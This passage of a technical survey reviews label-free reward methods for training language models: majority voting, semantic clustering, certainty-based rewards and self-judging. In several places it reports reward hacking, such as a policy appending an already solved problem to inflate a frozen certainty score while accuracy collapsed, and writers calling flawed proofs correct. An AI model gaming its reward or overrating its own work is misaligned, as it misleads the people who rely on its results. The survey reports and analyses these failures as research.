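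High reward accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. A rule that gave every response a reward of 0 would be right about every wrong response. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a pass@1 of 12.9% on AIME 2024, so this rule would have scored about 87%, only 5 points less than the vote, and the model would have learned nothing from it. (The figure is approximate, because Zuo and colleagues sampled more randomly during training than when they measured pass@1.)

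The share of rewarded responses that were correct is more informative. The starting model's most frequent answers made up 16.6% of its responses, so about 17 of every 100 responses received a reward of 1. About 13 of every 100 were correct, and 8 received the wrong reward. Roughly 6 of the 17 rewarded responses must therefore have been wrong.

Shen and colleagues counted the reward errors in their Llama run on the AMC questions. Over the whole run, the vote gave a reward of 1 to 30,281 responses, of which 14,571 (48%) were wrong. Reward accuracy was 61.5%, while giving every response a reward of 0 would have scored 58.5%. A model can evidently improve even when its rewards are less accurate than all-zero rewards would be. In another run, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 14.0% to 20.2% on AIME 2024, although in the last four updates its reward accuracy was just 61.4% and all-zero rewards would have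 scored about 80%.

Lucky hits therefore explain why most rewards are correct, but not why the model improves. GRPO responds to differences in reward within a group, and on a question with a wrong pseudo-label, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. The improvement must come from questions where the vote is right and from the effects that training on one question has on others.

Lucky hits also become rarer as training makes the model's answers more alike. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, reward accuracy fell from its initial 92% but stayed above 75%. Longer training can make the answers much more alike. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that ended up answering 0 to unrelated science questions and received full reward each time because all its responses agreed.

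*TR-ICRL* (2026) puts messages about rewards into the model's input instead of updating the model's parameters. It also shows the difference between label accuracy and reward accuracy. On AIME 2024, its majority answers were correct 16.6% of the time and its rewards 71.7% of the time.

### Semantic clusters as a softer vote

A majority vote treats an answer with three votes out of eight the same as an answer with one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, proposed a more gradual reward, which they call Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). It sorts the responses to a question into clusters with the same meaning and gives each response a reward equal to its cluster's share of the group:

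rᵢ = (number of responses in the same cluster as response i) / G,

where G is the number of responses. Training on this reward lowers the semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the clusters' shares.

In the first group of eight above, the rewards would be 0.5 for the answer 60, 0.375 for 72 and 0.125 for 48. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. It still reinforces the wrong majority answer, 60, but penalizes each correct answer, 72, only about a quarter as much as under a majority vote. Most of the penalty falls on 48, which appeared only once.

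The difference disappears when the clusters have only two sizes. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so any reward with two values gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. This happens in the second group, where one answer has two votes and six answers have one each. As another safeguard, EMPO skips questions whose semantic entropy is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. The first group has an entropy of 0.97, and the second has 1.91, close to the maximum of 2.08 for eight responses. A suitable upper threshold would therefore exclude the second group, but EMPO might still keep questions where a large majority of responses agree on a wrong answer.

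Zhang and colleagues kept training and test questions separate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics questions, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. Training with gold labels and the same number of samples per question gave 46.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1% to 50.1%, and training with gold labels raised it to 54.5%. But showing the untrained model five worked examples raised its score to 46.8%. Much of the gain on this test may therefore come from the model learning how to respond, which examples can also teach.

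### Which tasks allow a vote

In mathematics, simple rules can usually recognise that two answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 are the same, but the model has to state its answers consistently enough for the rules to work. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen base models directly with EMPO, but Llama base models gave such inconsistent answers that training failed. For Llama, they had to start with models already trained to follow instructions.

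Answers to multiple-choice questions are even easier to compare, but they leave little room for lucky hits. If all eight responses to a four-option question are wrong, they are spread over only three options, so at least three responses must agree and receive a reward of 1. This may be one reason the changes on GPQA were small and inconsistent, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B losing 1.4 points. Zuo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and most of the models started close to chance.

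For short answers in ordinary language, another model can check whether two answers mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues first used a model with 300 million parameters, but it grouped the answers poorly and training often ended in reward hacking. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to compare answers, worked better. It doesn't judge whether an answer is correct, but the reward still depends on this second model and its training data.

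Zhang and colleagues also selected questions that suited this method, removing those that asked for a proof or had a reference answer longer than 128 characters. Their results on "free-form" questions therefore cover only short answers. The selection used the reference answers, although the rewards did not, so a developer without reference answers would need another way to find suitable questions.

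*TTRV* extends voting to vision-language models, which process images as well as text, by rewarding each output according to how often it occurs. Longer outputs may require a less direct use of agreement. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method that used agreement between samples to create test cases, then judged solutions by whether they passed. This avoided comparing whole solutions with each other, but the method relied on a frontier model to get started.

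## The model's certainty as a reward

Voting works only where a program can find the final answers and tell which ones agree. Certainty rewards don't require this because they measure how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. The score covers the reasoning as well as the answer, and calculating it takes only one response. GRPO still samples a group of responses, but only to compare their scores.

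### Five measures of certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed a method called Intuitor, whose reward is self-certainty. This is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution, which makes every token equally likely, and the model's own distribution, averaged over the response. At one position it equals

−log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if all tokens are equally likely and has no upper limit.

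Two other methods reward low entropy. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce RENT in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, and Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce EM-RL in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. One version of EM-RL instead uses the average log-probability of the sampled tokens as the reward. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) introduce RLSC in *Confidence Is All You Need*, which uses the probability of the entire response.

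The remaining measure is the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens. According to He and colleagues, it comes from a method called RLSF, which considers only the tokens of the final answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages it over the whole response.

In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ is the model's distribution at position t, and yₜ is the token it drew there.

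| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(uniform ‖ pₜ) | Intuitor |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) | RENT, EM-RL |
| Trajectory log-probability | (1/T) Σ log pₜ(yₜ) | EM-RL |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) | RLSC |
| Top-two gap | (1/T) Σ (highest pₜ − second-highest pₜ) | RLSF |

These formulas can disagree about which of two distributions is more certain. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. At one position, two tokens share nearly all the probability. At another, one token is much more likely than the other three, which are equally likely.

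| | Two-way split | Clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Self-certainty | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| Negative entropy | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Log-probability of the top token | −0.51 | −0.36 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Top-two gap | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Self-certainty and entropy rank the two-way split higher because it gives two of the tokens almost no probability. The other measures rank the clear favourite higher, at least when the model samples the top token. The log-probability depends on which token the model samples, and its expected value is the negative entropy.

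Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however improbable. If the probabilities of the two least likely tokens in the two-way split fell to 0.001 each and the second token gained the lost probability, self-certainty would rise from 1.29 to 2.43. Entropy would fall only from 0.77 to 0.69, and the choice between the two leading tokens would be about as uncertain as before.

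Sequence probability also falls with length, so using it as a reward strongly favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 90%, a response of 50 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.5% and one of 100 tokens has 0.003%. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B with the logarithm of the sequence probability, response length and accuracy both fell rapidly. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens made Qwen2.5-1.5B write longer and longer responses until training became unstable.

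Li and colleagues derived RLSC from majority voting. The probability that two independent responses to the same question are identical is Σ π(y | x)², and it is highest when a single response has all the probability. Their loss for a sampled response is

−π_old(y | x) × log π(y | x),

where π_old is a frozen copy of the policy. Responses that were already probable therefore get the strongest push. But a vote counts answers, and several chains of reasoning can lead to the same one. If three chains with a probability of 20% each end in 72 and one chain with 40% ends in 60, a vote favours 72 and RLSC favours 60.

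Li and colleagues found that training improved when they added a small constant, such as 0.1, to the weight π_old. For a response of several hundred tokens, the constant is usually much larger than the probability π_old, so all responses get almost the same weight. It is unclear how much the model's certainty contributes to this version.

### When certainty and correctness diverge

All five rewards are based on the assumption that a model is more certain when it is right. He et al. trace the idea to older work that trained classifiers to make confident predictions on unlabelled examples. Zhao et al. cite evidence that language models are often less confident on unfamiliar tasks. Such a tendency can hold on average but fail on particular questions.

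This reward can fail when the model is confident in a misconception. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but a popular answer is 10 cents. Imagine that six of eight responses work through an equation and reach 5 cents, with an average log-probability of −0.30 per token. The other two fluently state 10 cents, with an average of −0.05. With these averages as rewards, GRPO gives the wrong responses an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones −0.58. With a majority vote as the reward, the correct responses would get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73.

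Uncertainty can also be appropriate. If a model can solve an equation equally well by factoring or by substitution, it should split its probabilities between the two, and an even split has an entropy of 0.69. Swift's *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, a page in a training library's documentation, summarises research which found that a small share of tokens has high entropy. These tokens, such as "wait" and "since", typically appear where the reasoning could go in different directions. A response that never reconsiders avoids some of these positions, so it can score higher.

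In a 500-token response, a single even split lowers the average certainty by only 0.0014. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn tiny differences between responses into large advantages, so nearly every question produces an update. Even if all eight responses are wrong, the update makes the most confident one more likely.

### Results on mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, without their answers. They compared the result with GRPO using gold labels and otherwise the same settings. The table shows percent accuracy with greedy decoding on MATH-500 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each cell gives the score before training, after training on self-certainty, and after training on gold labels.

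| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 / 53.0 / 56.0 | 0.0 / 9.9 / 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 / 61.2 / 63.6 | 9.3 / 15.3 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 19.0 / 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 / 77.0 / 75.8 | 22.0 / 30.0 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 / 83.4 / not reported | 35.8 / 35.6 / not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 / 47.6 / 49.4 | 10.6 / 13.4 / 12.7 |
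| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 / 37.2 / 37.4 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 |

On MATH-500, training on self-certainty came within three points of training on gold labels for every model with both results. Majority voting did slightly better than self-certainty on Qwen2.5-3B, at 63.6%. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained the most, partly because the untrained model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. A model also needs some initial ability. The same training left Llama-3.2-3B-Base at near-zero accuracy.

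The results depended on which model supplied the scores and how they were used. When a frozen copy of the starting model supplied them, the policy learned to exploit them. Around step 100, it began adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Using scores from the current policy avoided this, much as fresh majority votes work better than old ones. Training also collapsed when self-certainty was the objective itself instead of a way to compare sampled responses.

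The results also depended on the formula used to measure certainty. With token entropy as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak with entropy as with self-certainty, but its performance then declined steadily with entropy and held steady with self-certainty. The 7B and 14B models needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 responses per problem instead of 7, because the original settings caused collapse at the start of training.

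Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLSC for only 10 or 20 steps, on the questions of AIME 2024. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500 and from 13.3% (four problems) to 26.7% (eight) on AIME 2024 itself. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 26.8 points on MATH-500 but lost 3.4 points on GPQA. Li and colleagues did not compare RLSC with training on gold labels, and they acknowledge that the original model often did not function properly in their tests.

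Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-RL with GRPO and another algorithm, both trained on 60,000 examples with gold labels. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EM-RL equalled or beat both. They also lowered the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it was answering, without changing its parameters. With this adjustment, it matched or beat GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of 2024, on a test of scientific programming. The model had learned nothing new, so the improvement must have come from using its existing abilities more reliably.

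Gains on Qwen's mathematics models are weak evidence that certainty tracks correctness, because training for higher entropy, which makes a model less certain, can also produce them. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* (Wang) discusses an experiment in which an entropy term improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 performance by 27.4% without any reward for correct answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) cites the same experiment as a precursor to its own method, which lowers entropy instead.

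### Transfer from mathematics to code

Training on mathematics with Intuitor also improved programming. Qwen2.5-3B gained 6 points on LiveCodeBench, while training with gold labels slightly lowered its score. On CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of short programs, Intuitor raised the model's accuracy from 23.6% to 41.6%, and gold labels raised it to 34.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding self-certainty builds more general habits because the reward covers the whole response and not just the final answer. They observed that trained models began to write out their reasoning before the code.

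The advantage over gold labels mostly disappears in larger models. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B improved about as much with self-certainty as with gold labels. Qwen3-14B did not improve with self-certainty, and OLMo-2 barely improved.

The result for Qwen2.5-3B also depended on the KL penalty. With the standard coefficient of 0.005, the model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench. Without the penalty, it scored 8.1%, below its starting score of 9.3%. Removing the penalty lowered its MATH-500 score by only 1.4 points. The model's ability to write code therefore seems to have depended on staying close to its starting point.

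### Training directly on programming problems

Certainty rewards are a natural fit for programming because test cases take a lot of work to write, and voting is difficult when programs that look completely different can do the same thing. Jin and colleagues therefore left voting out of their study and compared four certainty rewards with gold rewards based on test cases.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, on 6,753 competitive programming problems. Each step used 64 problems with 16 responses per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. The table shows pass@1 on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench version 5, measured with four responses per problem.

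| Reward | Best reported accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (about step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Trajectory log-probability | 15.1% (about step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Top-two gap | 15.0% (about step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |
| Gold reward | 15.4% (step 100) | not reported |

Token entropy's early lead over the gold reward is only 1.2 points, or about 13 of 1,116 responses, and could be due to chance. Finding the peak also required test cases, which a developer without gold labels would not have. By step 80, with a limit of 16,000 tokens in testing, the gold reward was clearly ahead at 17.9%, compared with 14.7% for log-probability and 14.0% for token entropy.

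The models' responses changed more than their accuracy. In the main runs, the average length with the four certainty rewards fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 with gold rewards. With the certainty rewards, words associated with reasoning also became less than half as common, and repetition increased at least seventeenfold. Four of the five formulas average over tokens, so they do not directly favour short responses, but a model can raise the average by leaving out the uncertain parts of its reasoning.

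Responses did not always become shorter. In further experiments with token entropy, log-probability and the top-two gap, runs with 16 responses per problem ended with responses near the limit of 8,192 tokens, while runs with 8 or 12 ended with responses below 1,400. Jin and colleagues suggest that whether responses get longer or shorter depends on the strength of the training signal. The number of responses per problem alone cannot explain the difference, because the main runs also used 16. The model's probabilities became extremely concentrated whether responses got longer or shorter.

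To test whether certainty still indicated correctness, Jin and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem from models at step 105 and measured the rank-biserial correlation between certainty and correctness. This is the probability that a random correct response has higher certainty than a random incorrect one, minus the probability of the reverse. A value of 0 means that certainty does not indicate correctness, and 1 means that every correct response has higher certainty than every incorrect one.

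On all four measures, the correlation was weaker after training on self-certainty than after training on gold rewards. The model became more certain of both its correct and incorrect programs, so the certainty scores of the two groups overlapped more. Models trained on the other certainty rewards showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on MATH-500, where Intuitor separated correct from incorrect responses better than training with gold labels did. The two studies used different models, tasks and KL penalties, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

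Training on programming also weakened the model's mathematics. With the top-two gap as the reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60% between steps 80 and 105. In a separate comparison with a 16,000-token training limit, a model trained on random rewards did better on AIME 2024 than models trained on any of the four certainty rewards.

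Qwen3-4B is an important exception. It reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench version 5 with self-certainty rewards and 34.6% with gold rewards, and self-certainty stayed ahead until the run ended at step 105. On version 6 the two scores were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the model's greater capacity, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct reached 22.1% with gold rewards and at most 17.1% with certainty rewards. Longer runs would show whether Qwen3-4B also declines eventually, as He and colleagues found for certainty rewards on mathematics.

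### Certainty training as a warm-up

If certainty rewards help early in training but do damage later, a developer could start with them and then switch to gold rewards. Jin and colleagues tested this by switching models to gold rewards at different stages of certainty training and training them for 40 more steps. The model that switched after 50 steps of self-certainty reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as the 15.4% from gold rewards alone. Those that switched after 80 and 105 steps reached only 12.5% and 12.0%.

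A late switch lowered the score by less than half a point when the reward was based on token entropy or the top-two gap. The damage from self-certainty was harder to repair, perhaps because the model's responses had become too similar for GRPO to compare. So a short warm-up did not improve the final model, though it might reduce the number of problems that need test cases.

Zhao and colleagues had more success on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through the MATH problems on self-certainty and another on gold labels, and it scored 67.2% on MATH-500. Two passes with gold labels gave 64.4%, a difference of 14 problems out of 500. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards gave only 63.2%.

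Jin and colleagues advise developers to obtain verifiable rewards where they can, for instance by building artificial environments that check the model's work. Otherwise, they recommend using certainty rewards only early in training, with a moderate number of responses per problem and a high sampling temperature, which makes the responses more varied. Their results support the advice on temperature only if training stops before accuracy falls. With self-certainty, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 increased peak accuracy from 15.2% to 15.8%, but accuracy later fell to 11.0%. A KL penalty slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

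## The model as its own judge

Developers can also ask the model to grade its own responses, rather than inferring a reward from the agreement among its answers or its certainty in them. The training software samples a response, puts it into a second prompt, usually with some criteria, and asks the same model for a verdict or a score. This works for any text the model can read, including essays and proofs, which vary too much for majority voting.

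Developers can use the scores as rewards for GRPO or to build preference pairs, in which the highest-scoring response is preferred and the lowest-scoring one is rejected. They usually train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the policy.

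### The generation–verification gap

A model can learn from its own judgments only if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. The size of this advantage is called the generation–verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) measures it by having a model filter its own responses, then subtracting the accuracy of all the responses from the accuracy of those that pass the filter.

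Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. As a judge, it accepts a share a of its correct responses and a share b of its wrong ones. Then

gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p.

Let p be the share of a model's responses that are correct, and let a and b be the rates at which it accepts correct and wrong responses when judging them. If p is 25%, a is 80% and b is 20%, then 57% of the accepted responses are correct, which is a gap of 32 percentage points over p. If a equals b, the gap is zero. When the verdicts are used as rewards, GRPO on average favours correct responses if a is greater than b, and wrong ones if a is smaller.

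As with majority votes, the share of correct rewards is a poor measure of how good a judge is. Most of the model's answers to hard questions are wrong, so a judge that rejects nearly everything is mostly right about them.

The gap also has to exist within single questions, because GRPO only compares responses to the same question. If a model accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one, filtering out the rejected answers raises overall accuracy. But all responses to the same question get the same reward, so training on these verdicts changes nothing.

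The gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them can be larger on some tasks than on others. Checking the solution to an equation takes one substitution, while finding it may take many steps. But if a model misremembers the year of a battle, rereading the answer gives it no new way to find the error.

### From written principles to self-rewarding models

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. The model read two responses and a written principle, and chose the response that fitted the principle better. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. The resulting assistant was less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, but with too much training it became overly harsh and added stock phrases of reassurance to its answers.

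In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used one model to both write and judge responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written examples and on human rankings that taught it to score responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for DPO. The updated model judged the next round. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The responses more than doubled in length, and judges tend to favour longer responses. The experiment ended while the win rate was still rising, so it doesn't show where the rate would have levelled off.

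*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reported that training a model on its own judgements saturates quickly because it improves the model's responses but not its judging. The paper added a step in which the model compares its own judgements and is trained on the better ones. The win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length.

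*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ceiling to the fixed judge. Once a policy has learned every distinction the judge can make, the judge rates all its responses equally and the rewards provide no further signal. Updating the judge on its own verdicts could remove the ceiling, but it could also reinforce the judge's biases. *J-Zero* instead updates the judge on pairs of responses ranked by how they were produced, such as an answer assembled from solved subtasks and one written in a single attempt. The "zero data" in the paper's full title needs qualifying, since the judge starts as an existing reward model.

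Developers have also used self-judgement to train released models. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a stage in which the model uses written rubrics to compare its own responses to open-ended requests, and the results serve as rewards. Moonshot first trained the model to judge using preference data, then kept updating the judge on tasks with verifiable answers. This design still relies on human supervision and uses self-judgement to extend it to more prompts.

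### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested whether a model could replace human preference labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), doesn't score responses one at a time. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, and the labels then train a classifier or a reward model. The search maximises

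U = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labels) − (number of contradictions).

The first term is high if a pretrained model can predict each label from the others. The second counts pairs of labels that cannot both be true, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The weight α was usually 50.

For example, suppose the data contain the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. In each pair, one claim must be true and the other false. For a model with some concept of harmlessness, the labels are most predictable when both quoted claims are labeled true. If one were labeled true and the other false, no single concept would explain both labels.

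Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so ICM builds up the set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).
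6. Lower T and return to step 2.

Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search escape a bad start. With the published settings, ICM keeps a change that lowers U by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step, but only 2% at step 1,000.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after learning from different labels. The models judged solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pairs of assistant responses (Alpaca). They also judged which of two blog posts had a male author.

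| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (gold) |

On Alpaca, the only one of these tasks that concerns preferences, ICM beat human labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 of 933 test pairs. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority opinion of four. ICM therefore did better than noisy human labels at predicting a less noisy human consensus.

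ICM's labels also worked better than gold labels with the same number of random errors added. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's existing understanding more closely.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant. The pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on these labels provided rewards for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. For comparison, a second assistant was trained with a reward model that had learned from high-quality human labels. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants about the same average score. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

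On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM labels. On two difficult parts of the test it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on only 512 human labels by 6%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed even 5,000 human labels, and an earlier Anthropic report on Haiku models had also favoured ICM. These results make ICM a plausible substitute when human labels are scarce or poor, but they don't show that it can match a large set of careful human labels. No human raters compared the two assistants.

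ICM can also find only distinctions already prominent in the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem containing the word "sun", ICM predicted that reader's choices no better than chance. *Constitutional AI* relied on people to write the principles, and Wen and colleagues say ICM would still need people to write principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

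*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account consistent with this limit. It treats ICM and several related methods as searches for the behaviour with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. When several rules could explain a set of examples, such a search favours those that are already likely under the model. This helps when the likely rule is the correct one, but the search is unlikely to recover an arbitrary personal taste.

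### Attempts to reproduce and stress-test ICM

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports difficulty reproducing ICM with its published code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%. It then fell to about 46%, which is below chance, before the method had labelled all 256 examples, and a developer without gold labels would not have known when to stop.

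Much simpler methods came close to the published results. Putting a few examples with random labels into the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the difference between an unaided model and one that saw many gold labels. Adding two parts of ICM, reusing the model's predictions as new examples and removing contradictions, raised this to 83% to 100%. The original tests therefore left little room to show an advantage for ICM's more elaborate search.

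When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, the simple methods fell behind training on gold labels, which improved by around 10 points. Most of the unsupervised methods didn't improve, and some dropped to between 50% and 55%. They conclude that large sets of gold labels teach a model something new, while the other methods only bring out what it has already learned. They did not test ICM itself at this scale.

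Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, designed harder tests for related methods, though again not for ICM. In one, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 points. In another, the task was to sort political statements by whether they were true, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct label, as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no labels to check against.

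### Self-verification on arithmetic puzzles

He and colleagues tested self-judgement on Countdown puzzles, where the generation–verification gap should be large. The task is to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 53 from 4, 7 and 25 (4 × 7 + 25). Three numbers can be combined in up to 192 ways and four in up to 7,680, counting every order and bracketing, but checking a proposed expression takes only two or three operations.

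Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. After writing an expression, each model received a second prompt asking whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. It had to answer true or false.

The paper is ambiguous about the source of the reward. One sentence mentions a scoring program in connection with computing the rewards. But elsewhere the paper calls the model's verdict the reward used during training, and it reports a separate run with rewards from the program. It also reports that many of the rewards were wrong, which couldn't have happened if the program had supplied them. So the reward was almost certainly the model's own verdict, and the program measured how often that verdict was right.

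Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with a certainty reward. Reward accuracy fell at first, as the policy found wrong expressions that the judge accepted, but after about 200 steps it recovered and settled above 50%. True accuracy kept rising steadily, which is better evidence than the reward accuracy that the verdicts were useful.

The result also depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

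He and colleagues count self-verification as an external reward, like compilers and proof checkers. But in this experiment the model did the checking, and its reliability changed a great deal during training. The puzzle results show that self-judgement can work for longer than certainty rewards when answers are easy to check, but they don't show that it is as dependable as a program.

### Proofs and DeepSeekMath-V2

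Proofs in ordinary language are much harder to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors, so they had no useful advantage at verifying proofs over generating them. The researchers used human scores to create that advantage.

They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A verifier model learned to predict the scores, with a reward of

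1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

The verifier could still earn this reward if it reported a nonexistent error but predicted the right score. Mathematicians therefore also graded its written analyses, and a second model was trained to reproduce those grades. After the grades were added to the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

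The verifier then supplied rewards for training the model that wrote the proofs. When the writer had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find mistakes. Shao and colleagues discouraged this with the reward

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment) × (quality of analysis).

A worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the writer correctly explains its flaws, and 0 if the writer calls it perfect. A rigorous proof that the writer assesses accurately receives 1.

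In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' labels. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a proof received full marks if no analysis found an error that a further check confirmed. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these solutions, but the model relied on extensive self-judgement to find them. Its search for each proof started with 64 candidates and 64 analyses of each. DeepSeekMath-V2 is strong evidence that a model can learn to judge its own work when people teach it how.

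### How judges fail

A model that judges its own answers may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them, whereas human judges provide evidence that is independent of the model. Yang and colleagues warn that the less rewards depend on independent evidence, the more vulnerable they are to these correlated errors and to exploitation.

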